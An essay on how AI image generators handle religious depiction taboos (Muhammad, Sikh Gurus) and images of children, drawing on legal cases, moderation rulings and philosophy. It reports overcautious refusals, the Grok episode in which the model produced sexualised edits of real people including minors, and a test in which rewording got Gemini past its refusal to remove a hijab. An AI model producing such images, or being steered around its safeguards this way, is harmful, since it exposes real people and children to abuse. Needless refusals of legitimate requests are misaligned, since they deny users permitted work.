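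Painters under both Sunni and Shia rulers depicted Muhammad, although people often say that Sunnis forbid such pictures and Shia Muslims allow them. Painters in Herat, under a Sunni dynasty, showed his face around 1425, while painters in Shia-ruled Iran veiled it 150 years later. The longest illustrated life of Muhammad, the *Siyer-i Nebi* of 1595–96, comes from the Sunni Ottoman Empire and has more than 800 paintings.

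The rule fits the present better. Ali al-Sistani, the most senior Shia authority in Iraq, permits pictures of Muhammad that show due respect, and devotional portraits sell well in Iraq, Iran and Lebanon. Salafi scholars forbid all pictures of him and his companions. Many other Sunni authorities also object, although they have disagreed about what counts as a picture. Moustapha Akkad never showed Muhammad in *The Message*, his 1976 film about the prophet's life, and shot some scenes from Muhammad's point of view. Al-Azhar's clerics had given permission, but the Saudi-funded Muslim World League refused to approve the film. In 2015 al-Azhar itself opposed an Iranian film that hid Muhammad's face.

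Islam recognises other prophets besides Muhammad, including Noah, Abraham, Moses and Jesus. Several Muslim-majority countries banned the Hollywood film *Noah* in 2014 because it portrayed a prophet. An image generator that refused by default to depict "any prophet of Islam" would therefore stop Christians from using it to picture Jesus.

### The Supreme Court frieze

A marble frieze from the 1930s in the US Supreme Court's courtroom shows great lawgivers. Muhammad stands between the emperors Justinian and Charlemagne, holding a Quran and a sword. In 1997 the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a civil rights group, asked Chief Justice William Rehnquist to have the figure removed or sanded down, but he refused.

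Taha Jaber al-Alwani, a Sunni scholar, chaired the Fiqh Council of North America, which issues opinions on Islamic law. In a personal opinion published in 2000, he used traditional methods of legal argument to conclude that Islam has no firm prohibition on images. He added that the frieze deserved "appreciation and gratitude" from American Muslims because its makers had honoured Muhammad as a lawgiver in a country where many people misunderstood Islam.

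Al-Alwani's opinion shows that a prominent Sunni jurist could welcome even a non-Muslim's sculpture of Muhammad, with the face visible, in a government building. It gives less support for using an image generator to depict him. Al-Alwani was judging one respectful work that had been in place for about 65 years, whose purpose he could examine and whose removal would have been a public act. A generator produces any number of new pictures for purposes that mostly cannot be known. Under a *hadith*-based objection to making images, producing a new one is also very different from leaving an old sculpture in place.

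### The Hamline dispute

In October 2022 Erika López Prater, an adjunct instructor at Hamline University in Saint Paul, Minnesota, showed two paintings of Muhammad in an online art history class. One was the scene with Gabriel from the *Compendium of Chronicles*, which shows Muhammad's face. The other, from the *Siyer-i Nebi*, shows him veiled and framed by flames on the mountain where he received the revelations. López Prater had written in her syllabus that the course would include images of holy figures and had invited anyone with concerns to contact her. She also warned the class shortly before showing the paintings, so that students could look away.

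Aram Wedatalla, a student in the class and the president of the Muslim Student Association, complained to López Prater and then to the administration. Other Muslim students, who had not taken the class, supported the complaint. The university withdrew its plan for López Prater to teach the following term. In November an administrator told staff by email that the episode had been "undeniably inconsiderate, disrespectful and Islamophobic". The university's president, Fayneese Miller, later signed a message saying that respect for the Muslim students should have outweighed academic freedom.

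Muslim organisations then disagreed in public. CAIR's Minnesota branch backed the students, and its director condemned showing the images. The Muslim Public Affairs Council, a national advocacy group, defended the instructor. It acknowledged that many Muslims discourage or forbid pictures of the Prophet, but pointed out that others, especially Shia Muslims, have made them. CAIR's national office contradicted its Minnesota branch, saying it had seen no evidence that López Prater acted with Islamophobic intent. In 1997, CAIR had asked for the frieze to be removed. The two positions are compatible, since a court displays its frieze permanently to everyone who enters, while a teacher shows a painting briefly to students who have chosen to study it.

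In January 2023 López Prater sued the university, which conceded the same day that using the word "Islamophobic" had been a mistake. A week later the full-time faculty voted 71 to 12 to ask Miller to resign, and she later announced her retirement. López Prater argued, among other claims, that Hamline had discriminated against her on religious grounds by punishing her for not following one Muslim view. A federal judge dismissed several of her claims in September 2023 but let the religious discrimination claim proceed, and the parties settled the following year.

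Hamline's administrators were wrong to treat one Muslim position as the only one, but the students' objection was still sincere and common. Smarthistory explains that some Muslims do not want to see pictures of Muhammad, while others believe that no one should. Two warnings did not prevent the dispute because a warning helps only the first group.

The fact that Muslims made these manuscripts out of devotion does not justify having a generator draw Muhammad in the same style, because a generated copy does not share the originals' history. López Prater needed the fourteenth-century painting itself because it was evidence of what Muslims had believed and made, whereas a new picture would be evidence only of the model's training. For a student of Islamic art, a generator with web access would do better to point to the museum or library that holds the manuscript, which would also avoid making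 another image. Wikipedia faced the related problem of whether to keep such paintings in its article on Muhammad. The argument for generating new images is stronger for a Shia user who wants a devotional portrait like those that shops in Iraq already sell.

### Acted and animated Gurus

Sikhism began in Punjab in northern India around 1500 and had ten human Gurus, the last of whom died in 1708. Sikhs have since revered their scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, as a living Guru. Unlike Sunni Islam, Sikhism has central institutions that issue rulings on images. The Akal Takht in Amritsar is its highest temporal authority, and the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC) is an elected body that manages historic Sikh temples.

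ThePrint's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee takes down video after backlash over AI depiction* traces how the current rule developed. In 2003 the SGPC passed a resolution against actors playing the Gurus. In 2014 it allowed an animated film about the four sons of Guru Gobind Singh, the tenth Guru, but drew criticism for acquiring the rights for 40 million rupees. Two years later it let the Punjab government show the film from vans across the state. In 2018 the Akal Takht banned the feature film *Nanak Shah Fakir*. In 2019 an SGPC sub-committee extended the rule to animation. That year a sub-committee also allowed the release of another film only after its makers agreed to remove all references to a character who personified the sixth Guru. By 2022 the SGPC was seeking a ban on a partly animated film about the same four sons.

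In May 2025, Dhruv Rathee, an Indian YouTuber with more than 28 million followers, released a 25-minute video that used AI-generated animation to tell the stories of Guru Gobind Singh and the warrior Banda Singh Bahadur. The video also advertised his workshop on making such videos. The Week's *In soup for AI visuals of Sikh gurus Dhruv Rathee takes down* reports that the Akal Takht, the SGPC and the Shiromani Akali Dal, a Sikh political party, demanded its removal. Rathee withdrew it on 19 May. He said that many viewers had wanted him to keep it, but others felt strongly that any animated depiction of a Guru conflicted with their beliefs.

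Some of the complaints concerned accuracy. Professor Amarjit Singh of Guru Nanak Dev University told ThePrint that the video put plumes reserved for the Gurus' headgear on the *panj piare*, the first five initiated Sikhs, and gave the Sikhs green war flags. He also objected that it showed the young Guru crying after his father's death. Better research could have corrected the plumes and flags, but the video would still have broken the rule. The crying is harder to classify, because a historian might find it plausible that a nine-year-old wept for his father, but the professor considered it inappropriate to show.

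The authorities also gave different accounts of whom the rule covers. The SGPC's president, Harjinder Singh Dhami, listed the Gurus, the four sons and their families. The acting head of the Akal Takht, Giani Kuldeep Singh Gargaj, added Sikh martyrs. This difference determines whether the rule covers the half of Rathee's video about Banda Singh Bahadur, whom the Mughals executed and Sikhs honour as a martyr. Professor Singh said the SGPC requires actors who play Sikh generals to meet conditions such as having unshorn hair, which implies that it does not always object to such roles. He called on the SGPC to publish clear guidance, which one of its committees had discussed as early as 2000.

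Gargaj told the SGPC to publicise its earlier decisions and announced a meeting with technical experts to form a policy on AI animation. The SGPC has since taken its requests to AI companies.

### Why printed portraits are different

Dhami's statement that nobody may represent the Gurus "in human form" seems to rule out portraits. Yet printed pictures of the Gurus hang in Sikh homes and shops around the world. Many are based on the work of Sobha Singh, who painted a famous portrait of Guru Nanak, the first Guru, in 1969. The SGPC's own museum at the Golden Temple displays paintings of the Gurus.

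A 2026 dispute shows that the Akal Takht also expects people to treat such pictures with respect. The Wire (2026) reported in June that the Akal Takht had declared Punjab's chief minister, Bhagwant Mann, an adversary of the Guru, partly over a video that allegedly showed him sprinkling liquor on a photograph of the Gurus. Mann had said the video was an AI fake. The Akal Takht replied that two laboratories had found no sign of manipulation, and Mann's party answered that the laboratories' reports did not identify the man in the video. In its statement, the Akal Takht called the photograph a "widely recognised symbolic picture" of the ten Gurus and condemned its alleged treatment, but did not object to the picture itself.

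The word "symbolic" may be part of the explanation. A viewer can take a familiar portrait as a sign for the Guru without believing that he looked like that. This is harder when an actor plays him. Professor Dharam Singh, who wrote an encyclopedia of Sikhism, told ThePrint that nobody who plays a Guru can be like him, and that the actor will go on to play other roles. Viewers might then associate the Guru with a villain the actor has played, or with the actor's private life.

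That argument doesn't apply to animation, since an animated figure has no career. Dharam Singh thought that the SGPC had become too strict in extending its rule and that the 2014 film had taught young people about their history, though he accepted that the committee had to respect the growing number of Sikhs who objected. A better reason for restricting animation is that animators have to invent so much. A painter chooses one pose and expression, usually a serene one that other painters have used. An animator has to decide how the Guru walks, speaks, grieves and fights, and each decision may attribute behaviour to him that no source supports. The crying scene in Rathee's video is an example. Some relatives of the dead welcome an old photograph but don't want software to make it move, for a similar reason.

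Custom probably matters as well. Sikhs had known painted and printed portraits of the Gurus for generations before films prompted the SGPC to pass its resolution. The status of a still, AI-generated portrait is therefore uncertain. It resembles the accepted prints in its medium, but a single user can produce hundreds of variations with unfamiliar faces, and The Week reported that Dhami complained of "AI-generated visuals" as well as animation.

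The Sikh and Muslim cases show why a rule based only on who is depicted would fail. The table shows how such a rule would handle six requests.

| Request | Response among believers | Problem with a rule based on the subject alone |
|---|---|---|
| A calligraphic *hilye* describing Muhammad | An established devotional art | A ban on his name could block it |
| Muhammad with a veil and flames, in an Ottoman style | Some accept it and others object | A ban treats it like an insulting cartoon |
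| Jesus at the Last Supper | Most Christians welcome it; some Muslims and strict Presbyterians object | A ban on all prophets blocks mainstream Christian art |
| A still portrait of Guru Nanak | Sikhs widely accept printed ones | A ban is stricter than common practice |
| The same portrait, uploaded with a request to make him speak | The SGPC forbids animated Gurus | Permission for the portrait would also permit this |
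| Liquor poured over a picture of the Gurus | The Akal Takht condemns it | Permission for the portrait would also permit this |

A usable rule would need to specify at least the subject, the medium, the treatment and whether the face is visible. For the Gurus, it would also need to list the relatives and martyrs the restriction covers, and the authorities don't agree on who they are.

### What generators do now

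The best-known recent refusal comes from Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's xAI. Al Bawaba's *Laura Loomer asks Grok to generate AI image of Prophet Muhammad* (2026) reported in February that Loomer, an American political commentator, had asked Grok for a picture of Muhammad and posted the refusal on X. Grok replied that the overwhelming majority of Muslims consider such pictures deeply blasphemous, and described a "near-universal Islamic consensus" against them across Sunni, Shia and most other schools, regardless of style, historical context or good intentions.

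Grok's explanation was more informative than a generic error message, but part of it was wrong. It included the Shia in a near-universal consensus, which al-Sistani's position alone makes misleading. A user new to the subject would have come away believing that the ban had never changed, which Gruber's research contradicts. The explanation also failed to satisfy Loomer, who asked why a user in the United States should have to avoid offending Muslims, which raises the question of whether such norms bind non-believers. She urged her followers to try the same request on other models.

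According to *AI Program Refuses To Generate Image Of Muhammad*, a partisan article by Watson, ChatGPT gave a different reason for refusing, citing a "credible threat of violent backlash". If both reports are accurate, one model cited the beliefs of Muslims and the other cited the danger from a few of them. Many Muslims would find the second reason insulting.

Neither explanation is good evidence of company policy. When a separate filter blocks a request, the chat model may receive only a failure notice, and it can generate a plausible reason without access to the real one. A refusal may also depend on the wording, the model version or chance, so Loomer's post shows only what Grok did for one user on one occasion.

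*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) compared the rules of Stability AI, OpenAI, Midjourney, Microsoft and Adobe. Its list of explicitly forbidden content had no category for religious figures, though all five companies banned hate and "shocking" content. What shocks people depends on their culture, as the researchers point out, so a company could have counted a portrait of Muhammad as shocking or not. In its September 2026 system card, OpenAI does list religious figures among the categories that "should be protected against", but it does not specify which figures.

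Several studies have tested how image generators handle religion, but they did not focus on religious limits on depiction. Riccio and colleagues tried 161 prompts on five models, and the systems blocked 24% of the attempts. The prompts covered socially stigmatized topics, and the 20 on ethnicity, race and religion concerned depictions of ordinary people. *Seeing The Words* compared nine generators on the accuracy and appearance of biblical scenes, so it covers sacred figures from only one tradition, in which most believers want such pictures.

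In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a test of stereotypes by Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 29.9% of the prompts about religion, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3% of prompts on all topics. Google's model refused all three attempts at the prompt "Brahmin people in a general social perception", which mentions a Hindu priestly caste but no sacred figure. The researchers attribute such refusals to prompts that combine a group's name with a request to describe it. A high refusal rate on religious topics can therefore reflect caution about stereotypes rather than respect for aniconism.

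Generators can also mishandle religious norms about ordinary believers' clothing. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) recounts an October 2026 test in which the Guardian asked AI systems to alter pictures of believers. ChatGPT removed a woman's hijab, a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, but refused to remove a woman's dress. Gemini first declined to remove the hijab, then produced the woman with uncovered hair when the reporter asked for a more "western" look. The woman in the picture was AI-generated, so the edit exposed no real person. The test suggests that ChatGPT's safeguards recognised nudity far more readily than religious modesty.

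None of these tests compared several generators on requests for Muhammad, the Sikh Gurus, Jesus and the Buddha under the same conditions, and there may be no published test that does. A useful test would request each figure as a reverent portrait, a veiled or symbolic image, an animation and a caricature. It would repeat every request, because a single refusal could be chance. It would also record the pictures as well as the refusals, because a generator given a request for "the Prophet Muhammad" may produce a picture of an anonymous bearded man.

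## Images of children

Sexual imagery of minors falls under a universal limit, which developers should apply to every user. Other norms about pictures of children vary between countries and often between families, such as whether parents may post a toddler's bath photo or whether a newspaper may show a young defendant's face. Any default on these questions will displease some people, as it will for sacred portraits, about which Muslims and Sikhs disagree among themselves. A developer who confuses these varying norms with the universal limit will either allow abusive images as a local custom or refuse ordinary pictures.

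### The limit that no custom relaxes

An image generator should never produce a sexual image of anyone under 18. This rule covers altered photographs of real children and pictures of invented ones, whatever the artistic style, stated purpose or country. The rule is permanent, and nobody can waive it.

Children lack the capacity to consent to sexual exploitation. Parents, clergy and elders can't consent for them, because the right to protection belongs to the child. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, requires governments to protect children from sexual exploitation and abuse. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, applies similar reasoning to human exploitation. It tells reviewers to disregard any apparent evidence that a minor consented, according to *Iranian Make-Up Video for a Child Marriage*, a decision by the Oversight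 Board, which reviews Meta's moderation.

Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* that the European Union's amended AI Act bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material has no consent exception. National law may provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. A court can question a doctor who relies on that defence, but a public image generator can't check whether a user is a doctor.

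### Laws on drawn and synthetic images

Countries agree much less about sexual images in which no real child appears.

| Jurisdiction | How the law treats such images |
|---|---|
| Japan | The child pornography law protects real children. When legislators banned possession in 2014, they left out manga and anime, though general obscenity law can still apply. |
| United States | In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" images. Congress banned obscene ones, including drawings, in 2003. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that the Constitution protects private possession of such images at home, and prosecutors appealed. |
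| England and Wales | The law treats realistic synthetic images much like photographs. A 2009 statute also bans possession of certain pornographic drawings of children. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to criminalise AI tools designed to make abuse images. |

The EU has acted against both the companies that supply AI systems and the people who misuse them. The AI Act's bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems built to make the forbidden images and systems that lack adequate safeguards against making them, so they can apply to general-purpose generators. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In June 2026, negotiators agreed on a directive that, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), updates the criminal law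 to cover new technological offences. Digital Journal's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026) reported that these include using AI to produce abuse material.

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that legislators rushed the AI Act bans and added them through the wrong process. This criticism is a reason to watch how regulators interpret the bans, but it doesn't justify developers relaxing the limit.

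A developer could follow each user's local law and draw for a user in Tokyo what it refuses to draw for one in London. The best argument for this is that a wholly invented child does not exist and so cannot suffer. That argument has some force against criminal penalties for drawings, but less against a company's refusal to make them. One company's refusal, unlike a prison sentence, does an artist very little harm. A generator also cannot reliably distinguish an invented face from that of a real child whose photograph the user has described, and realistic fakes can waste the time of investigators looking for real victims.

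### Parents, courts and charities

France has legislated on pictures that parents publish of their children. The Sénat's *Garantir le respect du droit à l'image des enfants* (2023), a briefing on the bill, cites a study in which 53% of French parents had shared content about their children online. It warns that parents are not necessarily aware of the consequences for the child.

The resulting law, Journal officiel's *LOI no 2024-120 du 19 février 2024* (2024), makes parents jointly responsible for protecting their child's image rights but does not ban such posts. Parents must involve the child according to age and maturity. If they disagree, a judge can forbid one parent from publishing anything about the child without the other's permission. If their posts seriously harm the child's dignity, a relative or a child welfare service that has taken the child in can ask a judge to transfer control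 of the image rights. The French data protection authority can also seek an urgent court order when a website ignores a request to erase a minor's data.

Mallevaey (2024), in *Loi du 19 février 2024 sur le droit des enfants*, asks whether the law is incoherent, useless and incomplete. The law leaves a lot to parents' goodwill, since it sets no age at which a child can refuse and no fixed penalty for parents who never ask. American legislators have focused more on money. In 2023 Illinois became the first US state to require parents who earn income from videos of their children to set part of it aside for the children.

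Countries also differ over identifying children in court reports. In England and Wales, the law automatically forbids journalists to publish a picture that identifies a child involved in youth court proceedings. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that a state could not punish newspapers for printing a young defendant's name that they had obtained lawfully. An image generator can avoid most of this conflict by illustrating such a story with an invented figure who does not resemble the child.

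The Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024) concerned a Voice of America documentary that showed the names and faces of abused children. Most members valued its contribution to public debate in a country that has cracked down on independent media and failed to punish serious crimes against children. A minority would have removed it, because journalists could have discussed the crimes in detail without identifying the victims. The minority's argument is stronger when journalists can use an image generator to illustrate a story without showing any real child's face, as long as the audience knows that the picture is artificial.

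Plan International's Dutch branch used AI-generated pictures of girls in a 2023 campaign against child marriage, saying this protected the privacy and dignity of real girls. The charity has since adopted guidance against depicting individual children with AI. Appearing in a fundraising appeal cannot harm an invented child, but donors may feel deceived, and a picture of a miserable child can still demean the community it is meant to represent.

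### The "Napalm Girl" photograph

In 1972 the Associated Press published a photograph, which later won a Pulitzer Prize, of nine-year-old Phan Thi Kim Phuc running naked and screaming from a napalm attack in South Vietnam. In August 2016 the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted it on Facebook, which removed it as a "display of nudity", according to KQED's *After Facebook Censored Iconic Photo, Norwegian Newspaper Pushed Back*. Kim Phuc objected to the removal. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook also removed a post about her objection and suspended the account of the editor who had shared it.

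The newspaper Aftenposten had also put the photograph on its Facebook page. Facebook emailed the newspaper about it. Less than 24 hours later, before editor-in-chief Espen Egil Hansen had replied, Facebook deleted both the picture and the accompanying article, according to Index on Censorship (2016). On 9 September Hansen published a front-page letter to Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted the photograph the same day, and Facebook deleted her post within hours. The company then backed down, and her post was back by Saturday morning, according to The Local's *Facebook restores Norway PM's 'napalm girl' post* (2016).

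Hansen complained that Facebook's rules "don't distinguish between child pornography and famous war photos". A rule based only on what is visible, a naked child, cannot separate them. They differ in why the picture exists, how people use it and what the person in it wants. Kim Phuc's nakedness is part of the evidence of what the attack did to her.

Rediff's *Facebook reverses move to censor 'napalm girl' photo* (2016) quotes Facebook's explanation for its reversal, in which the company weighed the value of sharing an "iconic image of historical importance" against "protecting the community by removal". Facebook was thus protecting its users from nudity, and its statement did not mention Kim Phuc's interests. According to the South China Morning Post, it had removed the photograph even from her own page. An exception for iconic pictures also leaves out those that have not had time to become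 famous, although a photograph of a child wounded in last week's war may matter just as much.

### A make-up video for a child marriage

In January 2024 an Iranian beauty business posted a one-minute Instagram video of a beautician making up a girl for her wedding. The girl, whose face is clearly visible, confirms that she is 14. She says she would like to continue her education as well as marry. She explains that the groom's family kept asking until her father "gave her to them". Text over the video calls her the youngest bride of the year, and the caption advertises the salon's bridal services.

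The video drew about 10.9 million views, and 203 users reported it. Meta's human reviewers repeatedly found no violation. An automated system that looks for posts likely to go viral also flagged it, but the video was not viral enough to reach the review stage. Meta reconsidered only after one of its trusted partners (outside organisations with relevant expertise) raised the matter in February. Meta's specialists then removed the video.

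Meta's policy banned content that facilitates forced marriage but did not mention support for child marriage. To remove the video, the company therefore relied on the "spirit of the policy", an allowance for cases where a strict reading would defeat a rule's purpose. In October 2024 the Oversight Board upheld the removal for a different reason. It held that the existing rule already covered the video because the beautician was facilitating a child marriage by providing a service for it. Removing posts that no written rule clearly forbids is unfair to users, who can't know in advance what to avoid.

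The Board based its decision on international human rights standards rather than Iranian law, which allows girls to marry at 13 and boys at 15, or younger with permission from a guardian and a court. The international standards set the minimum age at 18 because children cannot give full, free and informed consent to marriage. In Meta's *Iranian Make-Up Video for a Child Marriage* (2024), the company agreed to state explicitly that forced marriage includes child marriage, but promised only to consider the Board's broader definition of facilitation.

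Facebook's reviewers saw nudity in the war photograph and missed its meaning. In this case, an ordinary filter would have caught nothing in the images, since a girl having her make-up done could be preparing for a school play. The footage broke Meta's policy because of the dialogue and the advertisement. The policy would have allowed similar footage in a news report or a campaign against child marriage.

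The girl may have been an actor. This matters for image generators because it separates harm to the girl on screen from harm to other girls. The Board's ruling still makes sense if she was acting, since the salon was offering its services to real child brides. The case for banning a picture that merely presents child marriage favourably is weaker. Most of the Board's members thought such content could help to normalise the practice. A minority found too little evidence that it causes harm and worried that a ban would suppress debate, and the Board left the question open. A generator should therefore illustrate child marriage for a textbook but refuse to advertise a child-bride salon. A flattering wedding scene with an invented 14-year-old falls between the two, and a developer who refuses it is relying on the theory that such images help to normalise child marriage, which researchers have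 barely tested.

### What generators do, and what changed after Grok

Developers generally treat requests involving minors more strictly than other requests, as OpenAI's training-data filters and Google's adults-only setting show. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour (posting as reservoirsamples) described a 2025 decision to "play it safe" with under-18s.

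Such safeguards failed in Grok, xAI's model, in late 2025 and early 2026, when users of X asked it to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. DW reported that the nonprofit AI Forensics analysed over 20,000 Grok images and found that more than half showed people in "minimal attire", of whom 2% appeared to be minors. Both figures are approximate, because nobody can reliably judge from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19. Filters have the same difficulty, which is a good reason to refuse sexual images of anyone who might be a minor.

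On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Payment may make users easier to trace, but it does not change what the model can generate. The following week X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use the Grok account to edit images of real people to show them in bikinis or similar clothing. It also introduced geoblocking, which stopped users from generating pictures of real people in swimwear or underwear in countries where the law forbids it. The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that the editing restriction was not yet working.

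Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports under EU law without assessing Grok in any of them. In these reports, X mostly treated the protection of minors as checking users' ages and controlling children's access to the platform. Those measures protect children who use X, but not a child who has never opened an account and whose photograph someone else uploads.

### Three hard requests

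A company that responds to the Grok scandal by refusing every picture of a child will prevent some abuse, but it will also refuse many people with good reasons to ask. An adults-only setting would block a nurse's request for an illustration of a measles rash on a toddler's chest, although the picture would not be sexual or show an identifiable child and could help parents recognise the disease. Anatomical drawings for a textbook on puberty also have a legitimate purpose, but they are a harder case because the generator cannot verify that purpose and a mistake would be grave. A public generator can reasonably offer a schematic diagram without a realistic body and leave detailed images to medical publishers, whose editors can check them.

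If a teacher asks for the Napalm Girl photograph, the generator should direct them to a news archive instead of making a new version. The original is evidence of a real attack, but an imitation would be a picture of a naked child without the history that justifies showing it. Refusing to restore one of Lewis Hine's early twentieth-century photographs of children working in American mills would be excessive. Hine took them to campaign against child labour, the children are clothed, and a refusal would only make that history harder to teach.

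Family photographs are the most common of these cases. Suppose a grandmother uploads a faded beach photograph and asks the generator to repair a tear across it. Refusing because the picture shows a real child in a swimsuit would protect nobody. A better rule would depend on what the edit changes. Repairing the tear leaves the child as she was photographed, but removing her clothes or changing her pose in a suggestive way would create something new and harmful. Less obvious edits, such as making the child appear to speak in an advertisement, raise the question of permission. In France both parents share responsibility for the child's image, and the child should have a say, yet the request comes from only one person. The generator could ask the user about permission before making an edit intended for publication, but not before a private repair.

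### Protecting the child and protecting the viewer

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, as saying of the new ban, "Behind 'nudified' images are real people." This is the main reason a rule that protects the person in a picture has a stronger claim to apply everywhere than one that protects viewers. Blocking users in France will not protect a girl in Lyon if someone in another country can make a nude image from her photograph and post it where her classmates can see it. To protect her, the developer has to stop all users from making such images.

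Viewers need less protection than the children depicted. Someone who dislikes nudity can turn on a filter or heed a warning, and is not harmed if a neighbour chooses differently. Viewers also want different things, so a single worldwide rule imposes some people's preferences on everyone else, as Facebook's did on Norwegian readers in 2016.

Protecting the person in the picture does not always mean refusing to show it. Kim Phuc wanted people to see her photograph, and communities can disagree about whether a news report shames or helps a child. The child's interests deserve weight everywhere, but outside sexual imagery, whether to show a picture may depend on the child and the place.

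Anyone can recognise the harm to a schoolgirl without sharing her religion. Believers could object that pictures of Muhammad and Guru Nanak also depict people, but the idea that a picture wrongs a prophet who died centuries ago depends on beliefs that many users do not hold. A recently dead Aboriginal singer is an intermediate case because she can no longer suffer but her relatives can, and outsiders can understand their grief without accepting any belief about spirits.

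## Whether a taboo binds people outside the community

Kindness is reason enough not to show a dead singer's portrait to her family. It is less clear why outsiders should avoid drawing Muhammad, or the details of a rock face, when the objection depends on beliefs they don't share.

A community may believe that a taboo on making or viewing an image applies only to its own members, or that it applies to everyone. Observant Jews avoid pork but do not think non-Jews do wrong by eating it. Some Muslims similarly avoid pictures of Muhammad without expecting non-Muslims to do so, while others believe that nobody should look at them. Both groups avoid these pictures, so a developer can't tell from their behaviour what they expect of everyone else.

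Even a sincere belief that no one may make a picture does not give an unbeliever a reason to comply. A hadith is a reason only for someone who accepts its authority. When Laura Loomer asked why an American user should have to avoid offending Muslims, she was asking for a reason she could accept as a non-Muslim. Four possible reasons are offence, an injured relationship, a people's control over its heritage and the risk of violence.

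### Disagreement, relativism and tolerance

Disagreement between cultures about pictures does not show that each culture is right for itself. Even if each were, it would not follow that everyone should respect everyone else's rules. People sometimes draw both conclusions anyway and skip the arguments above.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) distinguishes descriptive from metaethical relativism. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies have deep and widespread moral disagreements. Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. The first can be true even if the second is false, because one side of a disagreement may be mistaken. A metaethical relativist also has to show that reason can't settle the dispute. Some disputes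 about pictures are largely about facts. For example, a Yolngu elder who puts away photographs of the dead and a visitor who displays them may agree that nobody should harm a mourner's health, and disagree only about whether a photograph can make a mourner ill.

Relativism doesn't establish a duty of tolerance. If moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in one society and false in another. Someone who believes in universal moral truths can defend tolerance more directly, as John Locke and John Stuart Mill did.

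The philosopher David Wong tried to repair the link between relativism and tolerance by adding the principle that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them, assuming those others were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, people in different societies will often lack a shared justification, so the principle rules out more interference. It would protect Sikhs from a law that made their temples show an animated Guru, because a secular government could not easily justify that law to them. It would also leave outsiders free to draw, since a Sikh committee could not easily justify to an atheist a ban on animating a Guru at home.

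Wong later defended a more demanding value he calls accommodation, which means learning from people one disagrees with, compromising with them and preserving relationships with them. This could support some voluntary restraint. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Wong derives accommodation from the claim that any adequate morality must promote social cooperation, and that claim is universal, not relativist.

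### Offence

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the most careful version of the argument from offence in *Offense to Others* (1985). He was writing about criminal law, but his reasoning also applies to milder kinds of restraint:

1. Some conduct causes serious offence, which includes disgust, shock and affront to a person's deepest beliefs.
2. Serious offence reduces a person's freedom in the way a nuisance does, by seizing their attention and making them cope with it.
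3. Preventing it is therefore a good reason to restrict the conduct, though other reasons can outweigh this one.

Feinberg supports the second premise by asking readers to imagine a bus ride on which other passengers do thirty-one revolting or shocking things, such as eating vomit or smashing a corpse's face. Most readers would want some of these acts stopped even though nobody is injured.

Feinberg then weighs the offence against the conduct. According to Brubaker, a political scientist who reviewed the book in 1986, the seriousness of the offence depends on its magnitude, how easily people can avoid it and whether they chose to be exposed to it. The reasonableness of the conduct depends on its importance to the person doing it, its social value, the neighbourhood, whether less offensive alternatives are available and whether the motive is spite. A caricature of Muhammad does badly on these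 tests if it is on a billboard opposite a mosque, but much better if it is on one user's phone, where nobody else has to see it. Feinberg also gives free speech special protection. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, accordingly notes that followers of Feinberg would not argue for censoring Charlie Hebdo.

Many believers object mainly to the act itself rather than to seeing it. Feinberg calls their reaction "profound offence". Knowing that the act takes place is enough to cause it, and people who feel it think the act would be wrong even if it upset no one. If such offence counted in full, almost any unpopular act could become punishable, and, as the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart had warned, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously objects to. Feinberg avoids this result by refusing to restrict conduct because people are offended merely by knowing about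 it. He argues that their real complaint is that the act is immoral, and that a liberal state does not ban conduct for immorality alone.

Feinberg allows an exception for offence that is also personal. His example is a widow who learns that scientists are smashing her late husband's face in an experiment. For depiction taboos, this exception separates two otherwise similar cases. A singer's daughter who learns that strangers are generating pictures of her mother has a personal complaint, even if she never sees them. A Muslim who learns that someone abroad has privately drawn Muhammad does not, on Feinberg's account, although he may be equally distressed.

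Brubaker objects that this persuades only people who are already liberals. Someone horrified by the desecration of an icon, when told that liberals by definition cannot act on that horror, may give up liberalism instead. This is a fair criticism of Feinberg's attempt to convert his opponents. It is a weaker objection to using his tests to guide a company whose users have no shared view of what is sacred.

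Simpson makes a different objection. He distinguishes "raw" offence, which is an immediate reaction, from "processed" offence, in which a person dwells on what happened and what it meant. He argues that legal protection against offence can encourage the second kind and so produce more offence. An image generator might have a similar effect if it tells millions of users that all Muslims find a picture unbearable. This is speculation, since Simpson's argument is about law and rests on conjecture about how people come to take offence.

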